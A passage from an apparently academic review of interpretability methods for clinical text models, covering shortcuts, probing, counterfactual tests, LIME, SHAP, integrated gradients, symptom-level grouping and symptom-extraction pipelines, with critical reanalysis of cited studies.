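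When Cho and colleagues masked the telltale words in the training notes and retrained the model, it did not consistently rank patients better. Its probabilities became more realistic, but it caught fewer next-day discharges. The team acknowledges that some of the masked phrases were legitimate clinical planning. Whether such a phrase is a shortcut depends on who will use the prediction. A bed manager may want the surgeon's plan extracted from the notes, but the surgeon would learn nothing from it.

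In mental health, the shortcut can come from the interviewer's words. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024) reported that models could identify depressed participants from the questions asked by "Ellie", the virtual interviewer in a widely used set of American interviews. Watawana and colleagues extended the test to two more datasets, training some models only on the patient's words and others only on the interviewer's. On 116 Italian interviews, a Longformer (an encoder for long texts) reached an average F1 across the two classes of 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the patient's.

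In the English interviews, the simpler word-based model concentrated on a few questions, such as whether the participant still goes to therapy. The interviewer's follow-up questions depend on earlier answers, so they carry second-hand information about the patient, but they are not symptoms. The effect did not hold for the Longformer on the American test set, where it did worse with the questions (0.53) than with the patients' own words (0.68).

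Removing one shortcut can create another. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) replaced diagnosis terms in patient summaries with a placeholder, a common precaution. A text classifier then named the right diagnosis in 52.5% of cases, up from 49.1%. Deleting the terms instead gave 49.5%. The number and position of the placeholders probably showed how often, and where, the doctor had named the diagnosis.

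Some shortcuts also make predictions worse. When Mu and Chen suppressed internal features linked to formatting and other artefacts, their model predicted deaths better, even on notes from the same hospital. Its predictions got worse when they suppressed the same number of features linked to mortality. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which studies a severe form of lung failure, reports that curated clinical variables can also act as shortcuts when they stand in for the label, so a symptom pipeline can have this problem too.

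### Encoded but not used

Even if the final vector h contains reliable information about fever, the prediction may not depend on it. If changing "denies fever" to "reports fever" moves h by a vector d, then z changes by w·d. When d is at right angles to w, that product is zero and the probability does not change. A researcher could still train a second small classifier, with its own weights, to determine from h without error whether the note reports fever.

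Such a classifier is called a probe. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success shows that the vectors correlate with the property, but not that the model uses the property in its predictions. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, identifies this as the method's main limitation.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model. The researchers gave it 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%, in its written replies. A probe trained on its internal vectors separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98.

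The researchers call this a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but they subtract sensitivity from AUC, and the difference means little because these are different quantities. The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source would reach an AUC of about 0.83, so some of the 0.98 may reflect writing style. The researchers' intervention provides better evidence. They added a vector pointing from missed hazards towards detected ones, and even the strongest version corrected only 19 of 79 misses and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

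*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in models that answer questions about X-rays. Two of the models missed nearly every pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse), though probes could detect the condition in the models' internal vectors with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. On another dataset, many of the affected patients already had a chest drain. When the researchers left those patients out, the AUC for one model's probe fell from 0.79 to 0.60, because the probe had partly been detecting the treatment.

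Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from the model's vectors and seeing whether the predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test under that name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, warns that imperfect removal makes any change in the output hard to interpret. For example, deleting "fever" might damage what the model has encoded about infection in general.

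### Changing one fact and watching the output

A behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester changes one clinical fact in the text, such as replacing "denies fever" with "temperature 39.2", keeps everything else the same, and compares the two predictions.

In an early clinical example, *DECK*, Novikova and Shkaruta (2022) presented 23 tests for depression classifiers. They fine-tuned the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tweets and interviews. Six tests swapped pronouns, such as "he" for "she", which should make no difference. The other 17 added a sentence saying that a symptom from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, was present or absent. A model failed if its confidence in depression dropped by more than 0.1 after "I feel tired all the time" was added, or rose by more than 0.1 after "I feel rested and full of energy" was added.

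All three models did worst on suicidal thoughts, with average pass rates of 56% for BERT, 66% for ALBERT and 70% for RoBERTa. Results on the symptom tests had practically no correlation with ordinary accuracy, so a developer could not have predicted them from the usual figures. (Adding the failed sentences to the training texts also helped the models on other depression datasets.)

These pass rates are more worrying than they look, because a model that ignored the added sentence completely would pass every symptom test. Each failure therefore means the output moved noticeably in the wrong direction. For the same reason, a high score proves little. RoBERTa trained on the interviews did only slightly better than chance on ordinary test data (AUC 0.51), yet it passed several symptom tests more than 99.9% of the time. Novikova and Shkaruta say the tests can reveal a model's weaknesses but not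 establish its strengths.

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, applied the idea to eight large language models and 1,001 intensive care admission notes. They changed one vital sign or demographic fact at a time, for example raising the heart rate from 89 to 120, and asked each model to predict death in hospital and length of stay. They repeated the test with short templates that contained only the vital signs and demographic facts. The averages for predicting death were:

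| | Full notes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk moved in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |
| Predicted outcome flipped | 4.4% | 21.9% |

Random changes in predicted risk would go in the expected direction about half the time, so the models did respond to vital signs in full notes, but not very reliably. The researchers suggest that the surrounding text dilutes the effect of a single measurement. That is not always a mistake, since a faster pulse should matter less when the doctor also knows the patient's history. Their scale is also crude. It treats a rise in systolic blood pressure from 115 to 125 as a deterioration, so a model that responded by lowering an intensive care patient's predicted risk would count as wrong.

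Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, fine-tuned a model with nine billion parameters to choose among 24 diseases, then deleted one clause at a time from four invented patient stories. Without "dry silvery scales peeling off", the probability of psoriasis fell from over 99.99% to 0.12%, and the model chose impetigo with 99.59% confidence. Deleting "itchy red rash" had no measurable effect. In a story about asthma, no single deletion mattered, probably because the remaining symptoms were enough to identify the disease.

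The psoriasis result looks like sound dermatology, but the near-certainty about impetigo does not, because the remaining description fits several conditions. The test also used only four stories, all written by the person who ran it. On the underlying dataset, a simple classifier based on word frequencies was right 98.75% of the time, compared with 95.42% for the large model, so matching distinctive words is enough to do well there.

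Models can also be confident when hardly any findings are left in a note. Miok and colleagues trained a classifier on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict a long hospital stay. They then masked random words in an invented note about chest pain. The classifier gave 86 of the 500 masked versions a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including one that had lost the word "chest" and the shortness of breath. The result is less surprising because the note was unlike the training data, but a hospital could easily feed such a note to the software, and the output would look as confident as any other.

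Some tests keep the clinical facts of a case the same and change only how the case is described. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe the same cases in their own words. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), a much smaller test, found that irrelevant details changed Gemini's diagnosis in four of ten cases and ChatGPT's in three.

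### Models that write their own reasons

Large generative models seem to remove this problem because they can answer in the form of a domain-based explanation. When asked about the example note, a chatbot can reply that appendicitis is likely because the pain has moved to the right lower abdomen and the patient has no appetite.

The model produces this text one token at a time, using the same sort of computation as before, with vectors, attention and a final layer that gives probabilities. Pretraining uses cross-entropy on the next token, and later training typically favours replies that people rate highly or final answers that are correct. None of these objectives measures whether the written reason matches the computation behind the answer. Doctors usually justify a diagnosis of appendicitis with migrating pain, so a model trained on medical text will tend to write that justification, even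 if its answer depended on the word "denies".

Generative models also sometimes fail to use knowledge they encode when they answer. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested language models on inferences about clinical trials and used separate questions to check whether they had the necessary knowledge. The models often had it and still drew the wrong conclusion. They gave largely the same answers when asked repeatedly, which suggests that the errors came from systematic rules of thumb more than random slips.

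*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested language models on general text, not clinical notes. Most models were almost always right on positive statements and much worse on negated ones. Adding the negation consistently shifted their probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. Given "denies fever", a model could therefore lower the probability of fever and still answer that the patient has one.

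More capable models make fewer such errors, but a correct answer does not show that the stated reasons produced it. Reasons that a model writes after its diagnosis cannot have influenced that diagnosis. If the model writes the reasons first, they become part of the input for the diagnosis and may influence it, though the model can also reach the same answer directly from the note. Researchers can test for this influence by altering or deleting the reasons and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

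## Scoring words, and grouping the scores into symptoms

Attribution methods score each word or token of a note by how much it contributed to the prediction. A developer can apply them to a classifier that is already trained, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Three of the best known are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. All three compare the model's output with and without a word, but they differ in how they remove the word and in what access to the model they need.

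### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the note, often thousands, deletes a random set of words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple model g, which just adds up word weights, by minimising

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

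Here x is the original note, z is one of the copies, and f(z) is the classifier's probability for that copy. z′ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which words the copy kept. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance, so copies that lost only a few words count most. The user limits g to K words, and the weights of those words are the explanation. A weight of 0.2 for "abdomen" means roughly that copies with the word scored 0.2 higher than copies without it.

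Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated the idea with a flu patient, for whom sneezing and headache count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. These are clinical findings, but for text LIME scores single words, so "no" and "fatigue" would get separate scores. LIME also removes every occurrence of a word at once, so if a note has "denies fever" in the history and "fever 39.2" under the examination, "fever" gets one score for both.

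The method can still expose shortcuts that accuracy alone would not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished internet posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words behind one prediction included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

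### SHAP, with a worked example

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. For phrase i out of M phrases, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other phrases, |S| is the number of phrases in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those phrases are present. This is the same as adding the phrases one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when phrase i is added.

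Suppose each of three phrases in the example note can be present or absent while the rest of the note stays the same. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Phrases present | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.30 |
| "began around the navel" | 0.33 |
| "now in the right lower abdomen" | 0.45 |
| "denies fever" | 0.41 |
| Navel and right lower abdomen | 0.72 |
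| Navel and "denies fever" | 0.44 |
| Right lower abdomen and "denies fever" | 0.56 |
| All three | 0.83 |

"Began around the navel" adds 0.03 when it comes before "now in the right lower abdomen" and 0.27 when it comes after. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, so the phrase's Shapley value is the average, 0.15. "Now in the right lower abdomen" adds 0.15 or 0.39, which averages to 0.27. "Denies fever" adds 0.11 in every order. The three values add up to 0.53, the difference between 0.30 and 0.83.

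Deleting one phrase at a time from the full note would give 0.27, 0.39 and 0.11. Their total, 0.77, is too high because it counts the joint effect of the two location phrases twice. Together, these phrases add 0.42, of which 0.24 appears only when both are present. SHAP splits this 0.24 equally between them. The surgeon therefore sees positive scores for two places in the abdomen, but no indication that they form a single finding, the migration of the pain.

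Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive method has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Calculating the scores exactly is usually impractical, since even the 21 words of the example note have about 2.1 million subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of subsets, using the same kind of fit as LIME with different weights.

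The proof does not specify what it means for a word to be absent. In theory, SHAP averages the model's output over everything the missing words might have been, given the words that remain, but most implementations treat the words as independent or replace the missing ones with something neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that these definitions generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not independent.

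This matters a great deal for negation. Deleting only "denies" from the example note leaves "fever", so the altered note reports a fever. The score for "denies" then compares a denied fever with a reported one. Deleting both words instead compares a denied fever with no mention of fever.

### Integrated gradients

The third method needs access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input number changes slightly. The gradient alone would be a simple score, but it fails when the model is very confident. The sigmoid function that produces the probability p has a slope of p(1 − p), which is 0.14 when p is 0.83 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. At such high confidence, every word would seem unimportant, however much it had contributed.

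Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full note. For text, the baseline is usually a vector of zeros for each token. The formula scores one coordinate at a time, so a token's score is the sum over its coordinates. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer than an exact Shapley calculation needs.

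The drawback is that the comparisons involve unrealistic inputs. Halfway along the path, every word vector is half its normal length. No real note produces such an input, and the model was never trained on one.

| | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Outputs only | Outputs only, for Kernel SHAP | Gradients |
| How a word goes missing | Deletion | An average over alternatives, or a neutral replacement | Its vector shrinks towards a baseline |
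| What the scores add up to | Approximately the prediction, for copies near the note | The prediction minus a base value | The prediction minus the baseline's prediction |
| Main choice for the user | Number of copies, distance, K | Meaning of "absent" | Baseline |

### Attention weights

Before these methods became common for text, many researchers highlighted the words with the largest attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads text word by word. Two of their tasks used intensive care discharge summaries. On those tasks, the rank correlation between attention and gradient scores was only 0.38 to 0.47, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 for a much simpler model that averaged word vectors. For many texts, they also found very different attention weights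 that left the prediction practically unchanged. Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded more mildly that attention is a noisy predictor of a word's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed four tests for when it can serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this debate concerned models with a single attention mechanism. Current encoders have many, spread over several layers, so there is no obvious single set of weights to show a doctor.

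### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often rank the same words differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy every property in a small, reasonable set, and argue that researchers should therefore report the assumptions behind their scores.

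Some disagreement comes from chance. LIME runs the classifier on copies of a note with words deleted at random, so two LIME runs on the same note can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Using more copies reduces the problem but requires more runs of the classifier.

Other disagreements would remain even with unlimited computing power. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because it limits the output. The Shapley value assigns half to each input, because neither alone raises the output above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

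*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods of scoring tokens on a classifier that sorts medical abstracts into five categories without specific training for the task. One method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, which is now a common way to use attention. To compare two methods, the researchers took the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Two lists with 10 tokens in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

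The methods agreed more in the categories where the classifier did well. Agreement fell sharply for "general pathological conditions", where the classifier labelled only 6% of the abstracts correctly. So disagreement may be a useful warning that a prediction is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, since LIME and SHAP both work by removing words and could make the same mistake.

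### An early measurement of the trade-off

Testing an attribution method directly requires a model for which the true reasons for its predictions are known. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) used two such models alongside less transparent ones, all predicting death in hospital from intensive care admission notes. The transparent models were logistic regression on word frequencies and an explainable boosting machine, from the same family as Caruana and colleagues' 2015 pneumonia model.

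For one patient, SHAP picked out almost the same words as the logistic regression's actual weights, while LIME's list shared only two words with them. SHAP's match is less impressive because Lundberg and Lee had shown that, for a linear model with independent features, SHAP values follow directly from the model's weights. The match doesn't show how well SHAP would do on a neural network.

Naylor and colleagues then compared each model's AUC with two measures of explanation quality. Infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores predict the change in output when random noise is added to the input. Local Lipschitz compares the change in the scores with the change in the input when about a tenth of the words are replaced with similar ones. A low local Lipschitz value means that similar notes get similar explanations.

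| Model | Explanation | AUC | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird (neural network for long texts) | Integrated gradients | 0.836 | 0.0344 | 21.5 |
| BigBird | Plain gradients | 0.836 | 0.0643 | 32.8 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.811 | 0.0018 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | True weights | 0.811 | 0.0019 | 1.84 |
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.793 | 0.0006 | 0.11 |
| Explainable boosting machine | SHAP | 0.765 | 0.0033 | 0.40 |
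| Explainable boosting machine | True effects | 0.765 | 0.0036 | 2.10 |

BigBird had the best AUC and by far the worst explanations on both measures, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off because the measures are doubtful. The true explanation of the logistic regression should get the best possible score, yet SHAP's approximation scored better on both measures. The same happened with the boosting machine. Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result counterintuitive and recommend more work on the measure. The comparison across models is also unreliable because they added noise to word vectors for BigBird and to word frequencies for the others.

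The AUC column is more useful. Replacing the neural network with a logistic regression that anyone can inspect lowered the AUC by 0.025. Some other readable models did much worse. A set of 50 simple rules reached only 0.735, and a method for finding the best possible decision tree reached 0.510, hardly better than guessing, after an hour of searching. All of these models used words or short phrases as features, so their weights still had to be translated into clinical findings.

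### What LIME found in kidney-stone summaries

Miok and colleagues, whose kidney-stone classifier appeared in the previous section, examined how LIME behaves on real clinical notes. They had fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder, on the 467 summaries and defined a long stay as one above the group's median.

Their first test used deletion curves. For 20 summaries, they removed LIME's ten highest-ranked tokens one at a time and recorded the probability of the original prediction after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the probability should fall faster than when random tokens are removed. (The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores used for marked passages apply a similar idea.) Removing the first one or two tokens usually caused a sharp drop, and the curve was almost flat after the third or fourth. Random deletions had a weaker, more gradual effect.

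LIME found a few words that mattered, but most of its top ten had little effect, and a doctor reading the whole list could take the weaker entries too seriously. However, the curve may have flattened because removing the strongest words had already changed the prediction, so removing the rest could have less effect. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that such tests cannot distinguish a bad explanation from a model that behaves strangely on damaged input.

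Miok and colleagues next counted which words LIME selected most often across the 20 summaries. The top 20 included underscores, numbers and function words such as "no", "and" and "Your". When the team filtered these out, terms like "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" took their place. They treat the function words as a weakness of token-level explanation.

That is right about plausibility, but the high scores could still be faithful. "No" negates a finding, so filtering it out may hide something important. "Your" may come from the patient instructions at the end of a summary, and a model could well use the length or presence of that section as a shortcut. A developer would want to know about this even if a urologist would not. The team didn't test which explanation is correct.

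In the third test, described in the previous section, 86 of 500 randomly masked versions of an invented note (17.2%) still got a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. This is a problem for LIME too, because it fits its weights to the classifier's outputs on such damaged notes. The distance weighting helps by reducing the influence of the most damaged copies. It is hard to know how surprising the 17.2% is, because Miok and colleagues do not report the probability for the intact note.

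These tests cover one explainer on one small dataset. Miok and colleagues extend their criticism to SHAP without testing it, and they call LIME unstable without measuring how much its scores vary between runs. The prediction task is also unusual, because doctors write a discharge summary when the stay is over, so the text can contain direct clues to how long the stay was. The results are best taken as showing what can go wrong, and they don't provide an estimate of how often it does.

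### Restricting the scores to keywords

One response is to remove the uninformative words before the text reaches the model or the explainer. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) tried this on the same 467 summaries, using a program called RaKUn. RaKUn treats a note as a network in which each word links to the next, and selects as keywords the words that lie on many of the shortest paths. It then joins neighbouring keywords into phrases of two or three words. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT once on the original summaries and once on the keywords, with five-fold cross-validation.

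| Maximum input | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, keywords | F1, original text | F1, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 59.1% | 66.4% | 0.443 | 0.686 |
| 100 tokens | 62.3% | 68.8% | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| 512 tokens | 63.8% | 74.1% | 0.665 | 0.767 |
| 1,024 tokens | 67.5% | 73.9% | 0.690 | 0.743 |

The keyword model performed better at every length, but this doesn't establish that a more readable input improves accuracy, because the two models used different parts of the summaries. Many summaries ran to more than 6,000 tokens. The original-text model received only the first 512, while RaKUn selected its keywords from the whole summary. Some or all of the gain could come from text later in the summary. Drawing the keywords from the same 512 tokens would have settled this.

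Keywords are also a poor substitute for clinical findings. RaKUn has no medical knowledge, and it does not mark whether a symptom is present or denied. The settings exclude tokens shorter than three characters, which probably turns "no fever" into "fever".

To generate the explanations, the team let LIME delete only keywords and the clinical terms found by Med7, a program that recognises medical entities. On 20 correctly classified long stays, the area under the deletion curve fell from 0.742 to 0.668. This is a modest improvement, because a lower area means that the probability dropped sooner. The cause may be statistical, since LIME estimates a weight for each word from a limited number of copies and should do better with fewer words.

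The team also asked a large language model to write reasons for long stays, with and without the keywords in its instructions. Three specialists rated the reasons for ten patients on a five-point scale, without knowing which version they were reading. The average rating was 2.58 without the keywords and 3.15 with them. Most of the increase came from one specialist, whose average rose from 1.55 to 3.00. Another's rose from 2.73 to 3.11, and the third's fell from 3.45 to 3.33. Like the written reasons in Hou and Wang's survey, the reasons came from a separate model and could not show how ModernBERT had reached its prediction.

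### Adding up the scores by symptom

A more direct repair keeps the word scores and adds them up over clinical units. In the worked example, the surgeon would see 0.42 for migration of the pain instead of 0.15 for one place and 0.27 for another. The sum preserves the joint effect that the separate scores concealed. (If all three phrases had interacted, scoring the whole finding as one unit could have given a slightly different figure from adding the parts.)

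*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle to detect people at high risk of psychosis. The system uses transcripts of the PSYCHS, a clinical interview whose standard questions fall into 15 symptom domains, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt. The dataset had 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30, collected at 24 sites. Trained research assistants had labelled 83.6% of the transcripts as high risk and the rest as healthy controls.

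The system works in four steps:

1. A program compares the interviewer's words with the standard questions and cuts the transcript into symptom domains. Checked against human segmentation of 50 transcripts, it reached an F1 of 0.817.
2. A language model, Mistral 7B, rewrites each segment as a short summary in the third person.
3. A BERT-type encoder classifies each summary as high risk or control, and the majority decides the label for the whole transcript.
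4. SHAP scores the words, and the system averages the scores within each domain to produce a bar chart of symptoms.

It can also show the sentence with the highest average score, or have another language model write a brief narrative with a quotation from the patient.

With the full system, BERT's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 91.2%. Nearly all the improvement came from segmentation, which reached 91.8% on its own, while summaries without segmentation lowered accuracy to 81.0%. With ClinicalBERT, an encoder trained on medical text, specificity rose from 0.40 to 0.81 and recall fell from 0.96 to 0.93, so the system missed a few more people at risk but wrongly flagged far fewer healthy people.

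The full system's accuracy was about seven points higher than the baseline's, but this is not a like-for-like gain, because their test sets seem to have had different proportions of high-risk transcripts. The published recall, precision and accuracy fit a test set of 126 high-risk transcripts and 48 controls for the baseline, but 140 and 31 for the full system. A program that always answered "high risk" would have scored 72.4% on the first set and 81.9% on the second, so the baseline was 11.5 points better than constant guessing and the full system 9.4 points better. On the whole sample, 83.6% of which was high risk, such a program would roughly match the baseline's 83.9%.

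The gain in specificity is more convincing, because specificity does not depend on the share of controls. The samples were small, though, with 19 of 48 controls classified correctly before and 25 of 31 after. BERT's AUC hardly changed, from 0.94 to 0.95, so much of its benefit may have come from a better cutoff between the two groups. ClinicalBERT's AUC improved more, from 0.90 to 0.97. Organising the input by symptom at least doesn't seem to have harmed prediction.

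Clinicians clearly preferred the grouped explanations. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants rated how interpretable they found each format, from 1 to 5:

| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar plot of words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted words in the text | 2.50 |
| Bar plot of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 4.25 |
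| Symptom plot with one narrative | 4.32 |

The differences among the four formats that include sentences or narratives were not statistically significant, so a single sentence from the summary did about as well as a generated narrative, with less risk of invented content. An automated check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source. The questionnaire may also have encouraged high ratings. It described the system as more than 90% accurate, called this "very exciting", and explained that the team had designed different ways of presenting the results.

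These ratings measure plausibility. Fong and colleagues did not test whether the symptoms with the longest bars had determined the prediction, and the bars may not fully explain it. SHAP scores add up to the output for one segment, but the final label comes from a vote among segments, and averaging the scores by domain does not reproduce that vote. Mistral generated the scored words, so the patient may never have used them. The labels also describe the person as a whole, so a long bar for "ideas of guilt" means that this part of the interview resembled those of high-risk people, but doesn't establish that the patient has ideas of guilt.

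A deletion test at the level of symptoms would be straightforward. One could remove the segment on guilt, rerun the vote and see whether the result changes. A trial is needed to determine whether the preferred format also helps clinicians make better decisions.

Grouping can also make a shortcut harder to see. In the worked example, "denies fever" raises the probability of appendicitis by 0.11. A surgeon might notice that something is wrong, because fever normally counts towards appendicitis and its absence should not. But if the residents' template had said "reports anorexia" where other doctors write "no appetite", the classifier could have learned to recognise the template from that phrase. Grouping would then have added the phrase's score to a total for loss of appetite, which would have looked reasonable. Word scores would at least have let a developer compare the two wordings.

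Fong and colleagues could group their scores because the interview follows a fixed order and each question belongs to a known domain. An emergency note has no such structure. Before the scores for migrating pain can be added up, a program has to link "began around the navel" with "now in the right lower abdomen", and in doing so it has already extracted the finding.

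## How a symptom pipeline works and where its errors come from

The predictor in a symptom pipeline receives only the extracted findings, not the note, so if the extraction step wrongly records that the patient's pain has moved, no later step can correct the mistake. The effect on accuracy depends on how often extraction fails and how much the prediction relies on the incorrect findings.

### From the note to a prediction

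A typical pipeline turns the example note into a probability in five stages.

A symptom pipeline starts by finding mentions of symptoms. The simplest tool for this is a dictionary. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes*, built one with clinicians for long COVID, the lasting illness that can follow a COVID infection. It has 798 concepts and their synonyms in 25 categories, and a program searches each note for matching phrases. A similar program would find "vomiting" and "fever" in the example note. It would find "no appetite" only if the dictionary listed that phrase, and it would miss the migration of the pain, because the two halves of that finding are in different parts of the note. Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, report the same limitation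 in their system, which cannot combine "tumor" and "ovary" when other words separate them.

Next, the pipeline decides what the note asserts about each mention. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) distinguishes five possibilities, illustrated here with invented phrases:

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Present | "Vomiting" |
| Absent | "Denies fever" |
| Possible | "Possible rebound tenderness" |
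| Hypothetical | "Return if fever develops" |
| About someone else | "Brother had appendicitis" |

Mistaking a conditional instruction for a symptom can create a shortcut as well as add noise. Doctors write "return if fever develops" mainly for patients they send home, so if a pipeline records this as a fever, a classifier could use the false symptom to predict discharge.

The third stage maps each mention to a standard term, so "no appetite", "anorexia" and "not eating" count as the same finding. Many systems use SNOMED CT, an international catalogue that gives each clinical concept a number and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. Tang and colleagues use the phrase "HT runs in the family" to show why this mapping is difficult. "HT" can stand for hypertension or head trauma, so their program compares the sentence with stored examples of both. It then has to choose code 160357008, a family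 history of hypertension, over 38341003, hypertension itself, which would record the relative's condition as the patient's.

The pipeline then builds a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the patient. One way to do this is to use two numbers for each finding:

| Finding | Recorded as present | Recorded as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Pain migration | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of appetite | 1 | 0 |
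| Vomiting | 1 | 0 |
| Fever | 0 | 1 |
| Rebound tenderness | 0 | 0 |

Finally, a model computes the probability. With logistic regression, the calculation is

z = b + Σⱼ (uⱼ xⱼ + vⱼ yⱼ)

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the two numbers for finding j, and uⱼ and vⱼ are their weights. The sigmoid function then turns z into a probability. If the weight for recorded pain migration is 1.4, that finding multiplies the odds of appendicitis by e^1.4, or about 4, whatever the other findings are. A surgeon can read the weight and disagree with it.

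### When the note does not mention a finding

The row for rebound tenderness has two zeros because nobody recorded an examination. Many pipelines would enter "no" instead, which treats an unexamined patient like one whose examination was normal.

How much this matters depends on what doctors usually write down. Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, used the notes of 2,000 Dutch patients who had seen their family doctor with a chest infection. Annotators had marked each finding as present, absent or not reported:

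| Finding | Present | Absent | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 75.4% | 1.4% | 23.2% |
| Fever | 25.1% | 33.2% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 10.6% | 4.1% | 85.3% |
| Confusion | 1.0% | 2.1% | 96.9% |
| Crackles in the lungs | 23.2% | 61.1% | 15.7% |

(The published figure for unrecorded fever is 61.7%, but subtracting the other two figures from 100% gives 41.7%.) Doctors usually noted whether a patient had crackles, because they had listened to the chest. They hardly ever noted that a patient had no cough. Merging the last two columns would combine the third of patients who had no fever with an even larger group whose notes did not mention fever.

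A missing entry can also be informative. In the 2024 Dutch appendicitis data, doctors had recorded pain migration for 36% of patients with appendicitis and 5% of the others. They had recorded neither its presence nor its absence for about 63% and 94%, respectively. A recorded migration is 7.2 times as common in appendicitis (36/5), while a missing entry is 0.67 times as common (63/94), so a missing entry counts slightly against the diagnosis. This is probably because doctors tend to write the migration down when they hear about it. In a hospital whose template asks every patient about it, a missing entry would mean something else, and a model trained on the Dutch notes could make errors there.

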